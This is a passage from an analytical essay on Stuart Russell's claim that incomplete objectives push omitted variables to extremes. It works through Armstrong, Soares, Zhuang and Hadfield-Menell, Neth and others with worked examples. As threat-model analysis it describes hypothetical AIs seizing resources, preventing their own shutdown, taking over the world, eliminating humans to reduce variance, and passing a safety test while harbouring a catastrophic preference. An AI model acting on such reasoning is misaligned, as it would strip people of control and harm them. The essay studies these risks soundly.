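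Armstrong imagines an AI driving someone to the airport as fast as possible, much as Russell later did in *Human Compatible*. Travel time is the *stated objective*. The *unstated objectives* include limiting speed and acceleration, obeying traffic rules, and keeping the passengers and everyone else alive. Armstrong thinks the stated objectives are usually easier to define and the unstated ones more important. People leave the unstated ones out because they are complicated or because they don't come to mind, as when a passenger asks a taxi driver to hurry without adding that they want to arrive alive.

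Armstrong then explains that such omissions usually do no harm because, in ordinary conditions, an unstated objective either goes along with a stated one or hardly changes. A person whose heart is beating is normally alive and fairly healthy, so a machine told to keep hearts beating will usually protect health as well. A car trained on thousands of ordinary trips has never seen a driver kill the passengers. Strong optimization takes the machine out of these conditions. It may find a way to keep a heart beating in an otherwise ruined body, so that a beating heart no longer implies health. Armstrong concludes that optimizing the stated objectives will "typically" set other variables to extreme values, and that this becomes more likely as the optimization gets stronger and the environment less familiar.

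This explanation is better than the one Russell gave in 2014, because it accounts for people using incomplete objectives all the time without disaster. It also gives "extreme" a usable meaning: far from the conditions in which people and machines learned what to expect. But it does not quite establish the claim. When a correlation breaks, it no longer keeps the omitted variable within its usual range, but the variable could still stay where it was unless something pushed it. Armstrong himself later raised doubts about Russell's sentence in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*.

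One remedy that follows from Armstrong's account is to limit the machine's impact on the world, so that ordinary conditions persist and so do the correlations. He had worked on this idea, and Jessica Taylor was formalizing a similar one, but he found it indirect. He preferred a machine that could deduce the unstated objectives and act on them.

His method was inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes an expert's behaviour and infers the reward function that the expert seems to be maximizing. Many versions assume that the reward for taking action a in state s is a weighted sum:

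R(s, a) = α · Φ(s, a)

Φ is a list of measurable features of the situation, and α is a list of weights, one for each feature, which the program has to find. Suppose the features of a trip are minutes, jolts and deaths, and that drivers choose a trip with 30 minutes and 2 jolts over one with 25 minutes and 9 jolts. They accept five more minutes to avoid seven jolts, so each jolt must be at least as bad as five-sevenths of a minute. The program can now give comfort a weight, even though the instruction was only to hurry. Armstrong suggested using the stated objectives to limit the allowed weights and letting the program infer the rest from behaviour.

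Standard algorithms are often biased toward reward functions that are zero in most situations, because such functions are simpler. Armstrong did not want to build in this bias, since having too few objectives was the original problem. He hoped instead to estimate how complex human preferences are and to aim for a reward function of about that complexity.

### Spurious objectives and objectives that never vary

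Armstrong saw two difficulties with learning from examples. The first is that the machine will add objectives nobody has. Every successful trip to the airport increases entropy, a measure of disorder, and puts carbon dioxide into the air. A machine trained only on successful trips could infer that drivers want both.

Taylor and colleagues describe the same difficulty in image recognition. In a well-known parable, the US army trains a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones, and it works suspiciously well because all the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken in sunshine and those of American tanks under cloud. They add a story from the computer scientist Tom Dietterich, whose laboratory trained a classifier to identify insects on microscope slides. Technicians prepared different species on different days, and the classifier learned to recognize the size of the bubbles in the slides.

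Armstrong proposes including bad trips as well. These also increase entropy and carbon dioxide, so a machine can tell that neither makes a trip good. He warns that the machine must learn that these examples are bad without concluding that they are as bad as possible, since a driver who made a mistake wasn't trying to kill anyone. He ultimately wants it to sort all the variables that describe the world into stated objectives, unstated objectives, and free variables that people don't care about for their own sake.

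The second, harder difficulty is that the machine cannot learn that passengers should stay alive if nobody dies in any of the examples and no driver visibly slows down to avoid a fatal crash. Both trips in the comparison above involve zero deaths, so in the weighted sum the weight on deaths multiplies a difference of zero. The drivers' choice would look the same whether that weight was hugely negative, zero or positive. This is awkward for a method meant to recover what people forgot to say, because people take special care to hold some of the most important things constant.

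Armstrong proposes that the machine could ask people about possible objectives. He thinks this would work for simple ones, like a beating heart, but not for complicated ones, like health and well-being. For those, he would collect examples from very different environments, real or hypothetical, chosen by people or by the machine. He suggests a similar method for a machine whose picture of physics changes, such as when it discovers quantum mechanics. The machine could use its old picture to generate examples of what it would have done, then work out its objectives again from the examples that are still possible.

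Armstrong leaves aside how to separate people's preferences from their mistakes, but he recommends erring on the side of too many objectives. He reasons that people lose little if the machine treats some minor biases as preferences, but may lose something essential if it dismisses a real preference as a bias. His index lists three follow-up posts on "goal completion" over the next five weeks, beginning on 20 January with one on rocket equations.

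### A talk at Google and a broom that will not stop

Russell's comment also appeared in MIRI's research plans, although not always with the sentence about n and k. The introduction to Taylor and colleagues' agenda quotes his two problems, mismatched values and the pursuit of survival and resources, but omits that sentence. They correspond to two kinds of research, one on specifying goals better and one on limiting the damage when the specification is wrong.

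Taylor and colleagues give their own example of the damage. An AI system asked for a plan to cure Parkinson's disease might propose renting computers to search through possible treatments, or it might propose building robotic laboratories that work quickly and badly harm the biosphere. Two of the agenda's eight topics deal with the second kind of plan: how to reward a system for having few side effects, and how to make it stop once it has done the job well enough.

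Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, quoted Russell's sentence in full in a talk at Google and posted a transcript on the Effective Altruism Forum. One reader called the talk probably the best introduction to AI safety they had seen. Soares used the sentence to steer his audience away from thinking of AI risk as the Terminator or machines that wake up and rebel. It suits this purpose well because it describes a danger without mentioning consciousness or malice.

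Soares then made an argument that Russell had not made. He imagined the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia* as a program whose only goal is a full cauldron. The broom gets no extra credit for water beyond that point, but it keeps adding water because it maximizes its *expected* score and can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. There might be a leak, or "full" might mean slightly above the brim.

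Suppose the broom is 99.9% sure that the cauldron is full, and each further bucket halves the remaining doubt. If a full cauldron is worth 1 point, the next bucket raises the expected score from 0.999 to 0.9995, and the one after that raises it to 0.99975. Every further bucket raises the score, and the water on the floor doesn't lower it, because Mickey did not mention the floor. If he had deducted just 0.001 points for each spilled bucket, the broom would have stopped at once, since the next bucket adds only 0.0005.

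This supports the "often" in Russell's claim. Even an objective with a modest target can make almost any resource relevant, because almost any resource can slightly reduce the remaining doubt about whether the target has been met. This also partly answers LeCun's later complaint that only a fool would give a machine an open-ended objective, since an objective can become open-ended without anyone intending it. The argument is weaker where it assumes that the broom will pursue such tiny gains. Soares wrote the broom's procedure as "sorta-argmax", which finds an action with a fairly high score, not necessarily the highest. A broom that settled for a 99.9% chance of success would spill little water.

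### What happened to the sentence in quotation

AI Impacts reprinted the passage on 11 September 2017 and last updated the reprint in May 2020, without adding any assessment. In 2022 someone entered the sentence in a competition for arguments about AI safety, adding only Russell's name.

Wikipedia's article on AI alignment quotes a shortened version, in which a system "will often set" some "unconstrained variables to extreme values". The quotation comes just after a passage about social media platforms that optimized for clicks and left users addicted, and the article presents Russell as explaining such side effects. The editors kept "often", as the other direct quotations do, but cut the words about optimizing a function of n variables, where the objective depends on only k of them. A reader can no longer tell that the claim concerns optimizers, or that the unconstrained variables are the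 ones missing from the objective.

The Wikipedia article introduces the quotation by saying that "the omission of implicit constraints can cause harm", which is a slightly different problem from leaving a variable out of the objective. If a designer adds comfort to a car's objective, the car will weigh comfort against speed, but if the designer instead adds a constraint on acceleration, the car will accelerate right up to the limit, as Russell's airport car did. Wikipedia's wording does helpfully suggest reading "unconstrained variables" as the ones that a designer should have restricted and didn't. On that reading, the oxygen in Russell's ocean example counts as unconstrained.

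The people who quoted the sentence in these introductory settings mostly relied on Russell's name to support it. Soares introduced him as a co-author of the standard textbook, Wikipedia described him as a Berkeley computer scientist, and the competition entry gave only his name. The textbook-style notation also made the sentence more convincing. The exceptions were Armstrong and Soares, who opened an argument with the sentence and then gave their own reasons.

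### A derivation from Russell's own research centre

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which appeared more than six years after the Edge comment, proves something close to the sentence. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell leads at Berkeley. They thank Russell for his advice and list his 2019 book in their references, but not the 2014 comment.

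In their model, the world has L attributes that a person cares about, and more of each is always better. A robot's objective includes only J of them, where J is smaller than L. L and J correspond to Russell's n and k. The important assumption is that all the attributes compete, because a single constraint limits what is possible and raising any attribute leaves less room for the others. Each attribute also has a lowest possible value.

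In their first theorem, they prove that if the robot keeps improving its objective until the world settles into a final state, every attribute the objective leaves out ends up at its minimum. The proof is short. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the room this freed under the constraint to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would improve the robot's score, so the world could not yet have settled into its final state.

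Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Human utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 3 each and diversity and well-being at 6 each, for a total of 18. The designers tell the system to maximize only revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources towards these two, it can pass through a state in which all four are at 5 and the total has risen to 20. But it continues until revenue and engagement reach about 7.1 each and the other two reach zero. The total is then about 14.1, well below the original 18.

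The theorem replaces Russell's "often" with "always", but only under stated conditions. It also changes the role of "unconstrained", since diversity and well-being fall to zero *because* a constraint links them to revenue and engagement. The proof would fail for a variable like the heater in the driver's car, which takes nothing away from speed. The theorem therefore supports the version of the claim that Russell's examples in *Human Compatible* illustrate, but not the strict reading of his 2014 wording. How often omitted variables go to extremes depends on how often the world resembles the model.

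Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that reaching a minimum need not be a disaster, since the minimum might be tolerable. Their second theorem gives two conditions under which disaster follows. The first is, loosely, that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes either impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective of this kind eventually takes human utility below any given level, which is close to Russell's phrase "arbitrarily bad".

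They also prove that Armstrong's indirect remedy works in their model. If the recommendation system has to leave diversity and well-being at 6, it can raise revenue and engagement only to about 3.7 each, but the total rises from 18 to about 19.5. But the system must hold constant every attribute that people care about, including the ones nobody has listed.

### The idea without the sentence

In research papers from 2025 and 2026, Russell's idea appears more widely than his wording. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, cites in a footnote pages 137–38 of *Human Compatible*, where Russell begins his run of examples. The paper concedes that the tales of paperclips and surgically implanted smiles are "cartoon stories designed to make their point through exaggeration", but it also cites Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, who proved a theorem about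 the danger of leaving things out of an objective. A lawyer writing in 2015 would have had little to cite for that danger besides such stories and Russell's authority.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) says that a simple measure of value "inevitably" leaves out a vast number of constraints and dependencies, which makes the system vulnerable to severe side effects. The wording is stronger than Russell's, but the claim about what an optimizer does next is weaker, because only the omission is called inevitable, not the harm. The paper also draws on the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, for whom achieving a goal meant keeping many connected variables within desirable limits. Somebody would still have to list those variables, but a machine built on Ashby's principle would be less likely to push any of the listed ones to an extreme.

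Other recent work examines how wrong an objective can be before it becomes dangerous, whether or not it omits a variable. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) measures the information in an objective in bits. Unless the number of bits is astronomical, a sufficiently capable agent that maximizes the objective will cause a catastrophe. An agent with limited capabilities can still use a modest objective to do better than the status quo, which the paper calls "Goldilocks' Law".

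In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) trace the worry to a 2009 essay by Yudkowsky and to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, and do not mention Russell in their survey of earlier work. They also report an objection by Neth, who found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's result insightful but thought it covered too few kinds of objective, since designers may give a machine an objective that accounts for every attribute in a simplified form.

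Cross and colleagues therefore study agents whose values can differ from human values in other ways. In one example, an AI system controls two railway switches. People rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The agent agrees with them about the first three but rates the crash at 1. It would pass a test that allows disagreement about one setting in four, and if it were a strong optimizer, it would then choose the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that, in any finite world where people consider no state perfect, a test that allows even one such error can let a catastrophic agent through. They take this as a reason to limit how hard machines optimize, for example with Taylor's quantilizers, which choose from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the best one.

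The agent in this example omits nothing, and the theorem shows only that such an agent can exist. If training picked the misjudged setting at random and gave it a random value between 0 and 1, the agent would prefer the crash only 2.5% of the time.

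## The objection that the sentence is false or incomplete as written

Some of Russell's defenders treat his sentence as a known result. *AGI is likely to be cautious*, a LessWrong post, quoted the sentence and said it was probably untrue in the real world. A commenter objected that Russell was relying on "a straightforward claim from optimization theory", which the post had not addressed. The post's author thought this was fair but could not find the claim after searching online and leafing through *Convex Optimization*, a standard textbook by Stephen Boyd and Lieven Vandenberghe. The author asked for a reference, but was willing to assume that Russell was right about textbook optimization and returned to the argument about agents in the real world.

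If a variable has no connection with the objective, optimization doesn't push it in any direction. When an optimizer does drive a variable that the objective omits to an extreme, it does so because of some connection between the two, which Russell's sentence doesn't mention.

### Why unconnected variables tie

Suppose a self-driving car has to take a passenger to an airport 20 miles away, and its objective is to minimize travel time. Its top speed is 180 miles per hour. Ignoring the time it takes to speed up and slow down, the trip lasts

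T = 1200 / v

minutes, where v is the speed in miles per hour. T falls whenever v rises, so the optimal speed is 180, and the trip takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. The car also has a radio with a volume dial that runs from 0 to 10. Volume does not appear in the formula, and for now let nothing about the radio affect how fast the car can go. The trip then takes 6 minutes 40 seconds with the radio off, at volume 4 and at volume 10, and all of these trips are optimal.

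The same argument works for any objective. Let x stand for the variables in the objective f(x) and y for the omitted ones, and suppose that every allowed x can be paired with every allowed y. If (x*, y*) is an optimal solution, replacing y* with any other allowed value y′ gives another allowed solution. Its score is still f(x*), because f does not depend on y, so it is optimal too. A more powerful optimizer may find x* sooner, but the objective still gives it no basis for choosing one y over another.

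The objective doesn't determine the volume, but the choice of algorithm can. Minimizing travel time amounts to maximizing speed, which is a linear problem. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for such problems, moves between corners of the allowed region, where speed and volume are each at an end of their range. It therefore sets the radio to either silent or full volume. Interior-point methods, the main alternative, stay away from the edges while they search and usually finish near the middle of the equally fast solutions, with the volume around 5. An algorithm that starts from the car's current settings and changes only what reduces travel time leaves the volume unchanged.

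Russell's literal sentence is therefore true of the simplex method, but for reasons unrelated to the optimizer's power. Chance can also produce extremes. If 100 independent variables each take a random value, the probability that at least one lands in the lowest or highest 1% of its range is about 87%. But the danger from such extremes would not grow as the machine got better at its task, and that growth is what makes Russell's warning worrying.

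### What the passenger forgot

The example of a car going 180 miles per hour in *Human Compatible* doesn't fit the 2014 wording, because the objective depends on speed. One could instead treat the danger the passenger forgot to mention as a separate variable, measured, say, by the energy the car would carry into a crash. That energy grows with the square of the speed, so it is nine times as high at 180 as at 60. Danger is then an omitted variable, and the fastest trip maximizes it. But it isn't unconstrained, because the car's speed determines it, so the example still doesn't fit. It does fit the 2019 wording, since people do forget to mention danger.

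The passenger's next instruction, to go as fast as possible within the speed limit, moves the problem to acceleration and braking. Suppose the limit is 60 mph and the trip takes 20 minutes, plus the time lost in starting and stopping. The car loses about 13 seconds at a comfortable 2 metres per second squared, and about 3 seconds at 8, which is close to the most that ordinary tyres can grip. An optimizer whose only objective is to minimize travel time will therefore choose the roughest possible ride to save 10 seconds on a 20-minute trip.

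An omitted variable can be coupled to the objective without being pushed to an extreme. The passenger doesn't mention engine temperature either, and it affects travel time because an engine loses power when it is too cold or overheats. This coupling means the fastest trip keeps the engine in the range its manufacturer recommends. An omitted variable reaches an extreme only if the objective keeps improving as the variable moves in one direction.

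### Ten units to divide

The link is easiest to see when two goods share a supply. Suppose 10 units of a resource can be divided between x, a good that the objective includes, and y, a good that people care about but the objective omits. Then x + y ≤ 10, and neither can be negative. An optimizer that maximizes x sets x to 10 and y to 0. There is no tie this time, because giving y even a tenth of a unit leaves at most 9.9 for x.

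If y had its own supply of 10 units, every value from 0 to 10 would score equally well, as the radio settings did. The optimizer drives y to zero only because a constraint forces a trade-off between the two goods. Taken strictly, then, "unconstrained" excludes the variables that optimization pushes to extreme values.

Now suppose that x satiates at 6, so further units add nothing to the score. Every plan with at least 6 units of x is then optimal, and the optimizer may leave y with anything from 0 to 4 units. Satiation doesn't fully protect y, though. If y had 7 units before the optimizer started, it must lose at least 3.

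Textbooks describe the difference with a *shadow price*, the amount the best possible score would rise with one more unit of the resource. The shadow price is 1 if the score keeps rising with x, and 0 if the score stops rising once x reaches 6, because the optimizer then already has more of the resource than it can use. An optimizer gains by taking units from y only if the shadow price is above zero.

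Diminishing returns alone do not reduce the marginal value of x to zero. If the score is 1 − 2^(−x), the tenth unit of x adds less than 0.001 to a score that is already above 0.998. It still adds something, so the optimal solution allocates nothing to y.

Russell's 2014 comment does contain a source of scarcity. In the passage that AI Impacts reprints, the line just before the famous sentence is about machines acquiring resources. If a machine can always use more energy and matter, both have a positive shadow price, and anything else that needs them competes with the machine's task. But resource scarcity would explain only some of his cases, since the speeding car is dangerous without acquiring anything.

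### How rare are exact ties?

One good defence of the literal sentence is that exact ties hardly ever occur outside mathematics. Suppose the radio draws 50 watts at full volume and the engine needs 400 kilowatts to hold the car at top speed. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows roughly with the cube of the speed, so switching the radio off would raise the top speed by about 0.004% and save about a sixtieth of a second. An exact optimizer would therefore turn off the radio, along with the heated seats and the reading light. On this view, almost every omitted variable affects the objective at least slightly, and an exact optimizer will push each one to a limit unless another effect opposes it.

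This is correct, and it makes Russell's "often" more plausible than it first seemed from the radio example. But a gust of wind affects the trip far more than the radio does, and no real car could find its best plan to within a sixtieth of a second. An optimizer responds to a slight link between a variable and its objective only if it is precise enough to detect the gain. Many of the variables it can push this way are also harmless, like the reading light.

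### A target instead of a maximum

Armstrong, who had built on Russell's sentence in 2016, later doubted it for a different reason. He thought that even if the variables are linked, an optimizer gains little by pushing any of them far when its objective is something ordinary.

His example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional production yields 10 widgets, efficient production 15 and new methods 30. Dominating the world's widget industry yields 10,000, and taking over the world and devoting the universe to widgets yields 10^60. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible will find the last option attractive. An AI that wants exactly 10,000 also has reason to seek a great deal of control. But if the designers ask for 15, or for between 20 and 30, the AI can simply do its job. Armstrong's rule is that the more unusual an AI's target values are, the more useful control of the world is to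 it.

The car can have a moderate target too. Suppose the passenger asks to arrive in 20 minutes, and the car's score is −(T − 20)², which is 0 for a punctual arrival and falls the earlier or later the car arrives. A steady 60 miles per hour takes 20 minutes and scores 0. Driving at 180 arrives 13 minutes 20 seconds early and scores about −178. Unlike the objective that sent the car to its top speed, this one favours ordinary driving over arriving as soon as possible.

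The target removes the push towards high speed, but it does not rule out dangerous driving. The car could race to the airport at 180, wait in the car park for 13 minutes 20 seconds, and pull up at the terminal exactly on time. This trip scores 0, the same as the steady one.

### The push returns as variance

Armstrong then answered his own doubt. He wrote that Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others had already said that modest targets are unsafe, using examples like an AI that takes over the world and builds cameras to be sure it has made exactly 15 widgets. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on malignant failure modes, describes a similar agent that wants only ten paperclips but keeps working to become surer that there are ten, much as Soares's broom kept fetching water. Armstrong noticed that some people found such scenarios far-fetched, so he looked for a simpler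 way to make the point.

The cameras and the extra paperclip checks deal with doubt about what the machine has already done. Armstrong starts instead from random events that raise or lower production. If the world is uncertain, so is the travel time T, and the car can only maximize its expected score. To see what this involves, write T − 20 as the sum of T − E[T] and E[T] − 20, where E[T] is the average travel time. Squaring the sum and averaging it gives

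E[−(T − 20)²] = −Var(T) − (E[T] − 20)²

The cross term disappears because T − E[T] averages zero. Var(T), the variance, measures how widely the travel time spreads around its average.

The car can make the second part zero by driving normally and arriving after 20 minutes on average. But it still loses points for the variance, and can improve further only by reducing it. The best possible variance is zero, which is highly unusual for a trip on public roads, so the moderate target still rewards an extreme value. Armstrong thinks that in the real world a widget-making AI might build excess capacity, take control of its supply chains and remove any humans who might get in the way. Few nations would tolerate an AI that limited their power, so those humans could include most people.

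The argument works for the car in a simple example. Suppose traffic causes no delay on 90% of trips, a 5-minute delay on 9% and a 12-minute delay on 1%. At 60 miles per hour, the average delay is 0.57 minutes and the variance is about 3.37, so the expected score is −3.37 − 0.57², or about −3.69. The car can do better by driving faster and waiting at the airport if it is early. At 80 miles per hour, the drive takes 15 minutes without delays, leaving 5 minutes to spare. The car is late only on the worst 1% of trips, by 7 minutes, so its expected score is −0.49. At 150 miles per hour, the drive takes 8 minutes, so even the longest delay doesn't make the car late, and the score is 0.

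An exact optimizer will therefore drive at 150 miles per hour or more, although at 60 it would complete the trip the passenger asked for on time nine times out of ten. Because of the uncertainty, the fast trip now scores higher than the steady one. This restores the incentive to speed that the target had removed, and danger again rises far above its ordinary level.

### How far this rescues Russell

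Armstrong's argument makes many more variables relevant to the task of a machine with wide reach, even when its target is moderate. For the car in the calculation, only speed could reduce the variance. A car that could also change traffic lights, close roads or order other drivers off them could use all of these powers to reduce it, because traffic causes the delays. One reader of Armstrong's post added that rival AIs, companies and countries are also a source of variance, since any of them might take over the world and stop the machine's work.

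But the car can gain at most 3.69 points by controlling its surroundings, and it gets 3.2 of those by going from 60 to 80 miles per hour. The most dangerous driving, from 80 to 150, adds only 0.49. If the designers deducted half a point for driving faster than 80, the car would stay at 80. They would have to think of the danger first, which is Russell's complaint about patching, but a small, crude penalty would be enough. With an open-ended objective, the possible gains can be so large that any fixed penalty of ordinary size becomes negligible.

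The difference is greater still for taking over the world, because an attempt might fail. Suppose an AI with a target of 15 widgets runs an ordinary factory that makes 15 on average, with a variance of 1. Its expected score is −1. If a takeover would yield exactly 15 widgets when it succeeds, but has a 1% chance of failing and yielding none, its expected score is −0.01 × 15², or −2.25. The AI does better running the factory unless the takeover's chance of failure is below about 0.44%. For an AI that wants as many widgets as possible, even a one-in-a-billion chance of 10^60 widgets is worth 10^51 on average, far more than the 10,000 from dominating the industry.

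So reducing variance would lead a machine to remove humanity only if it were very capable and could be almost certain of success. Armstrong may have had such a machine in mind. For a weaker one, drastic plans would add more variance than they remove.

Changing the shape of the objective offers only limited help. Armstrong notes that the push to reduce variance does not depend on the square, because any score that peaks at the target bends downwards on both sides and so penalizes spread. Designers might instead give full marks for any arrival between 15 and 25 minutes and none otherwise. A car driving at 60 then gets full marks on 99% of trips. Driving at about 93 would secure the last 1%, so some push towards speed remains, but the gain is only a hundredth of the full score. Scoring only the *average* travel time would remove the push to reduce variance, but a plan that takes 10 minutes half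 the time and 30 minutes otherwise would then score as well as one that always takes 20.

The radio example still holds. If the volume does not affect travel time, it does not affect the variance either, so every setting scores equally well. Armstrong answers his own doubt by showing that ordinary targets can produce extreme behaviour, but the omitted variable must still be linked to the objective.

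### The repaired claim

All these cases fit one rule. Let V(y) be the best score the optimizer can reach when an omitted variable has the value y. When the optimizer chooses a plan, it in effect chooses the y that maximizes V(y), so the omitted variable's final value depends on the shape of V.

| Omitted variable | How the best possible score changes with it | Its value in an optimal solution |
|---|---|---|
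| Radio volume, with no link to speed | Stays the same | Anything from 0 to 10 |
| Engine temperature | Peaks in the normal range | Normal |
| Danger, when the car minimizes travel time | Keeps improving as danger rises | The highest possible |
| y, when the optimizer maximizes x | Falls by 1 for each unit of y | 0 |
| y, when x satiates at 6 | Stays the same up to 4 units, then falls | Anything from 0 to 4 |

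If V keeps improving as an omitted variable moves in one direction, all the way to its limit, every optimal solution puts the variable at that limit. This is a very simple theorem, and it holds without the qualifier "often".

A NeurIPS referee reached nearly the same rule in 2020 when reviewing a paper by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, whose first theorem shows that omitted attributes fall to their minimum. The referee restated the theorem as saying that if moving in some direction strictly increases what an agent can gain elsewhere, an optimal agent goes as far as it can in that direction. This was partly a criticism, because the referee thought the assumptions about strict increase were "doing a lot of work" and a hasty reader might think the paper had shown more. Another referee praised the paper for formalizing Russell's informal sentence. Both were right, since the formal version adds the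 condition that Russell's sentence lacks.

The rule also extends to optimizers that don't quite reach the optimum. Suppose each unit of y lowers the best possible score by at least s points. An optimizer that gets within ε points of the optimum can then leave y with at most ε/s units. When the objective is x, each unit of y lowers the score by one point, so an optimizer within half a point of the best score leaves y with no more than half a unit. When a variable has little effect on the best possible score, a nearly optimal plan may leave it at almost any value. The roughest braking saved only 10 seconds, so a car that only has to come within 10 seconds of the fastest trip can brake gently.

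This explains why better optimization can be more dangerous even when the objective stays the same. Suppose the score is 1 − 2^(−x) and there are 10 units to divide between x and y. An optimizer that comes within 0.01 of the best score might leave y with as many as 3.5 units. If it improves to within 0.001, it can leave y with at most about 1 unit, so people lose most of what remained of the second good for a score gain of at most 0.01.

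The best repaired version of Russell's claim is therefore roughly as follows: when an objective leaves out something people care about, and changing that thing in one direction always lets the machine do noticeably better, a strong enough optimizer will push it close to the limit of what is possible. "Often" then belongs in a separate claim, that people frequently give machines objectives that meet this condition. No theorem can establish this second claim, because it depends on which objectives people choose and on how those objectives are connected to everything else in the world.

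Most of Russell's examples at least partly satisfy the condition. The cancer machine gains from every additional test subject until no people are left, while the ocean machine's need for oxygen is eventually met, as the need for x was at 6 units.

### What counts as extreme

The repaired claim uses "extreme" to mean at or near a limit, but people in this dispute use the word in several ways. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove their result about lowest possible values. Armstrong writes about unusual values, and the car that drives at 150 to be punctual is extreme only in his sense, since it could go faster. Whether a value is extreme can also depend on which variable is measured. A volume of 5 is in the middle of the dial, but if the passenger prefers 5, the distance from the preferred volume is zero, the lowest possible value. *AGI is likely to be cautious* objects that extreme values of unconstrained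 variables are not well defined, and suggests asking whether a machine's actions are reversible. That is closer to what people fear, although the post admits that reversibility is hard to define too. Someone who switches between senses can easily make the claim look stronger than it is, by proving that a variable reaches a limit and then concluding that something terrible has happened.

Two sets of conditions are meant to show when pushing a variable to its limit causes harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the objective always rewards more of each attribute it includes, which rules out satiation. To guarantee disaster, they also need an omitted attribute that can fall far enough and *compactness*, roughly the condition that a world pushed far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, quotes Russell's sentence as the intuition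 behind the argument but finds compactness both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the omitted attribute may reach its lowest value before any harm occurs. It is too strong because it excludes every measure of welfare that has a floor, although optimization can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes two other conditions. Under *Minimal Balance*, every best possible state keeps at least one omitted attribute above its minimum, so an optimizer that drives them all to their minimums misses the best outcome. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted attribute is above its minimum now, and any possible state with that attribute at its minimum would be worse than the present. Optimizing the incomplete objective then eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing.

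The 10-unit example shows why such a condition is necessary. Suppose people start with 5 units of each good and the optimizer moves everything to x. If their welfare is the sum of x and y, it stays at 10, so they lose nothing even though y is at zero. If their welfare is x multiplied by y, because each good is useless without the other, it falls from 25 to 0. Actual Balance holds only in the second case.

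Whether people end up worse off also depends on where they start. In one of Neth's examples, people care equally about happiness and beauty, and each further unit of either takes more resources to produce than the last. An optimizer that maximizes happiness alone ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. People who began with 3 units of each are worse off, since their total falls from 6 to 4.25. People who began with 2 of each are slightly better off, although they could have had about 3.3 of each.

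## The objection that real agents and trained networks are not textbook optimizers

The repaired claim is about an optimizer strong enough to find a nearly perfect plan. Some critics accept that such an optimizer would behave roughly as Russell says, but doubt that AI systems resemble it. A real machine has limited knowledge of the world and can't undo everything it does. Its behaviour may come from training rather than from a search for the best plan, and it may understand people well enough to know what they forgot to mention.

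### Caution about what cannot be undone

*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that an optimizer is likely to choose extreme values only if it knows its environment perfectly. Its example is a machine that is far smarter than humanity and wants only paperclips. The machine could commit the whole solar system to making them, but undiscovered physics might make that plan a poor one, or a distant civilization might detect the power output and destroy the machine. According to the post, a machine facing such unknowns would concentrate on learning and make paperclips only from resources it was sure it could spare.

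The post's author had looked for Russell's claim in Boyd and Vandenberghe's textbook without finding it, and added a second argument in the comments. Textbook methods let an optimizer try any values in any order, but in the real world each state depends on the one before it, and some states are irreversible. If a black hole swallows the Earth, no later action restores it. An agent can learn how good a state is by entering it or by building a model of the world and consulting that. The author thinks using a model is much safer, and expects an intelligent agent to gather evidence through reversible steps. The author also suspects that extreme states are irreversible more often than moderate ones, but calls this the most "handwavy" part of the argument.

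A machine can still push variables to extreme values when it is uncertain about the effects of its actions and can't reverse them. Take the 10 units divided between x, which the objective includes, and y, which it omits. Suppose each starts with 5 units, and the machine can move only one unit a day from y to x and can't move any back. Each transferred unit is equally likely, as far as the machine knows, to yield 0.5 or 1.5 units of x. Each transfer therefore adds 1 unit of x on average, so a machine that maximizes the expected amount of x makes all five transfers, and y reaches zero after five days. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem doesn't require the robot to search freely either. The robot only has to keep improving its objective until the world settles into a stable state.

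A machine that lacks information will wait if it expects to learn something useful and would lose the chance by acting now. Suppose the paperclip machine can clear a forest and build a factory worth 10 points. There is a 5% chance that the forest contains a compound worth 100 points, which clearing would destroy. If the machine spends a year surveying the forest first, the factory will be worth only 9 points. Waiting has an expected value of 0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 9 = 13.55 points, compared with 10 for clearing the forest now, so the machine waits.

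This caution gives people a year in which they might notice the machine's plan, but 95% of the time the machine still clears the forest. If it can collect samples of every species for 1 point and grow the compound from them later, it does even better by clearing the forest at once, with an expected score of 10 − 1 + 0.05 × 100, or 14 points. How much people value the forest does not affect either calculation. The post's author largely concedes this, writing that caution "probably doesn't make our survival any more likely". A machine could store human DNA in case it ever needed people again, and then it would not regard killing them as irreversible.

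The machine in Russell's remedy delays acting because it is uncertain about what people want, so it may learn that they want to keep the forest. The paperclip machine is uncertain about how to make paperclips, so what it learns will save the forest only if the forest turns out to be useful for making them.

Several commenters thought that caution could itself be dangerous. To look for threats in distant parts of the universe, a cautious machine might want a better telescope than humans have ever built, which would take a decent share of the Earth's resources, and it would want to make sure nobody could switch it off in the meantime. Armstrong's argument in *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* supports this concern, because a machine that wants to avoid surprises has a reason to control whatever might cause them. One commenter pointed out that a machine could take control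 of the Earth without killing anyone, and decide later whether killing people would be a mistake. People would then have lost control even though the machine had avoided every irreversible step.

The post's author suspects that a machine only slightly smarter than people might not be cautious until it had improved itself. If so, it could do irreversible damage first. One reply warned that a cautious machine might also lose out to a reckless one. The fate of whatever people forgot to mention would then depend on the least careful machine.

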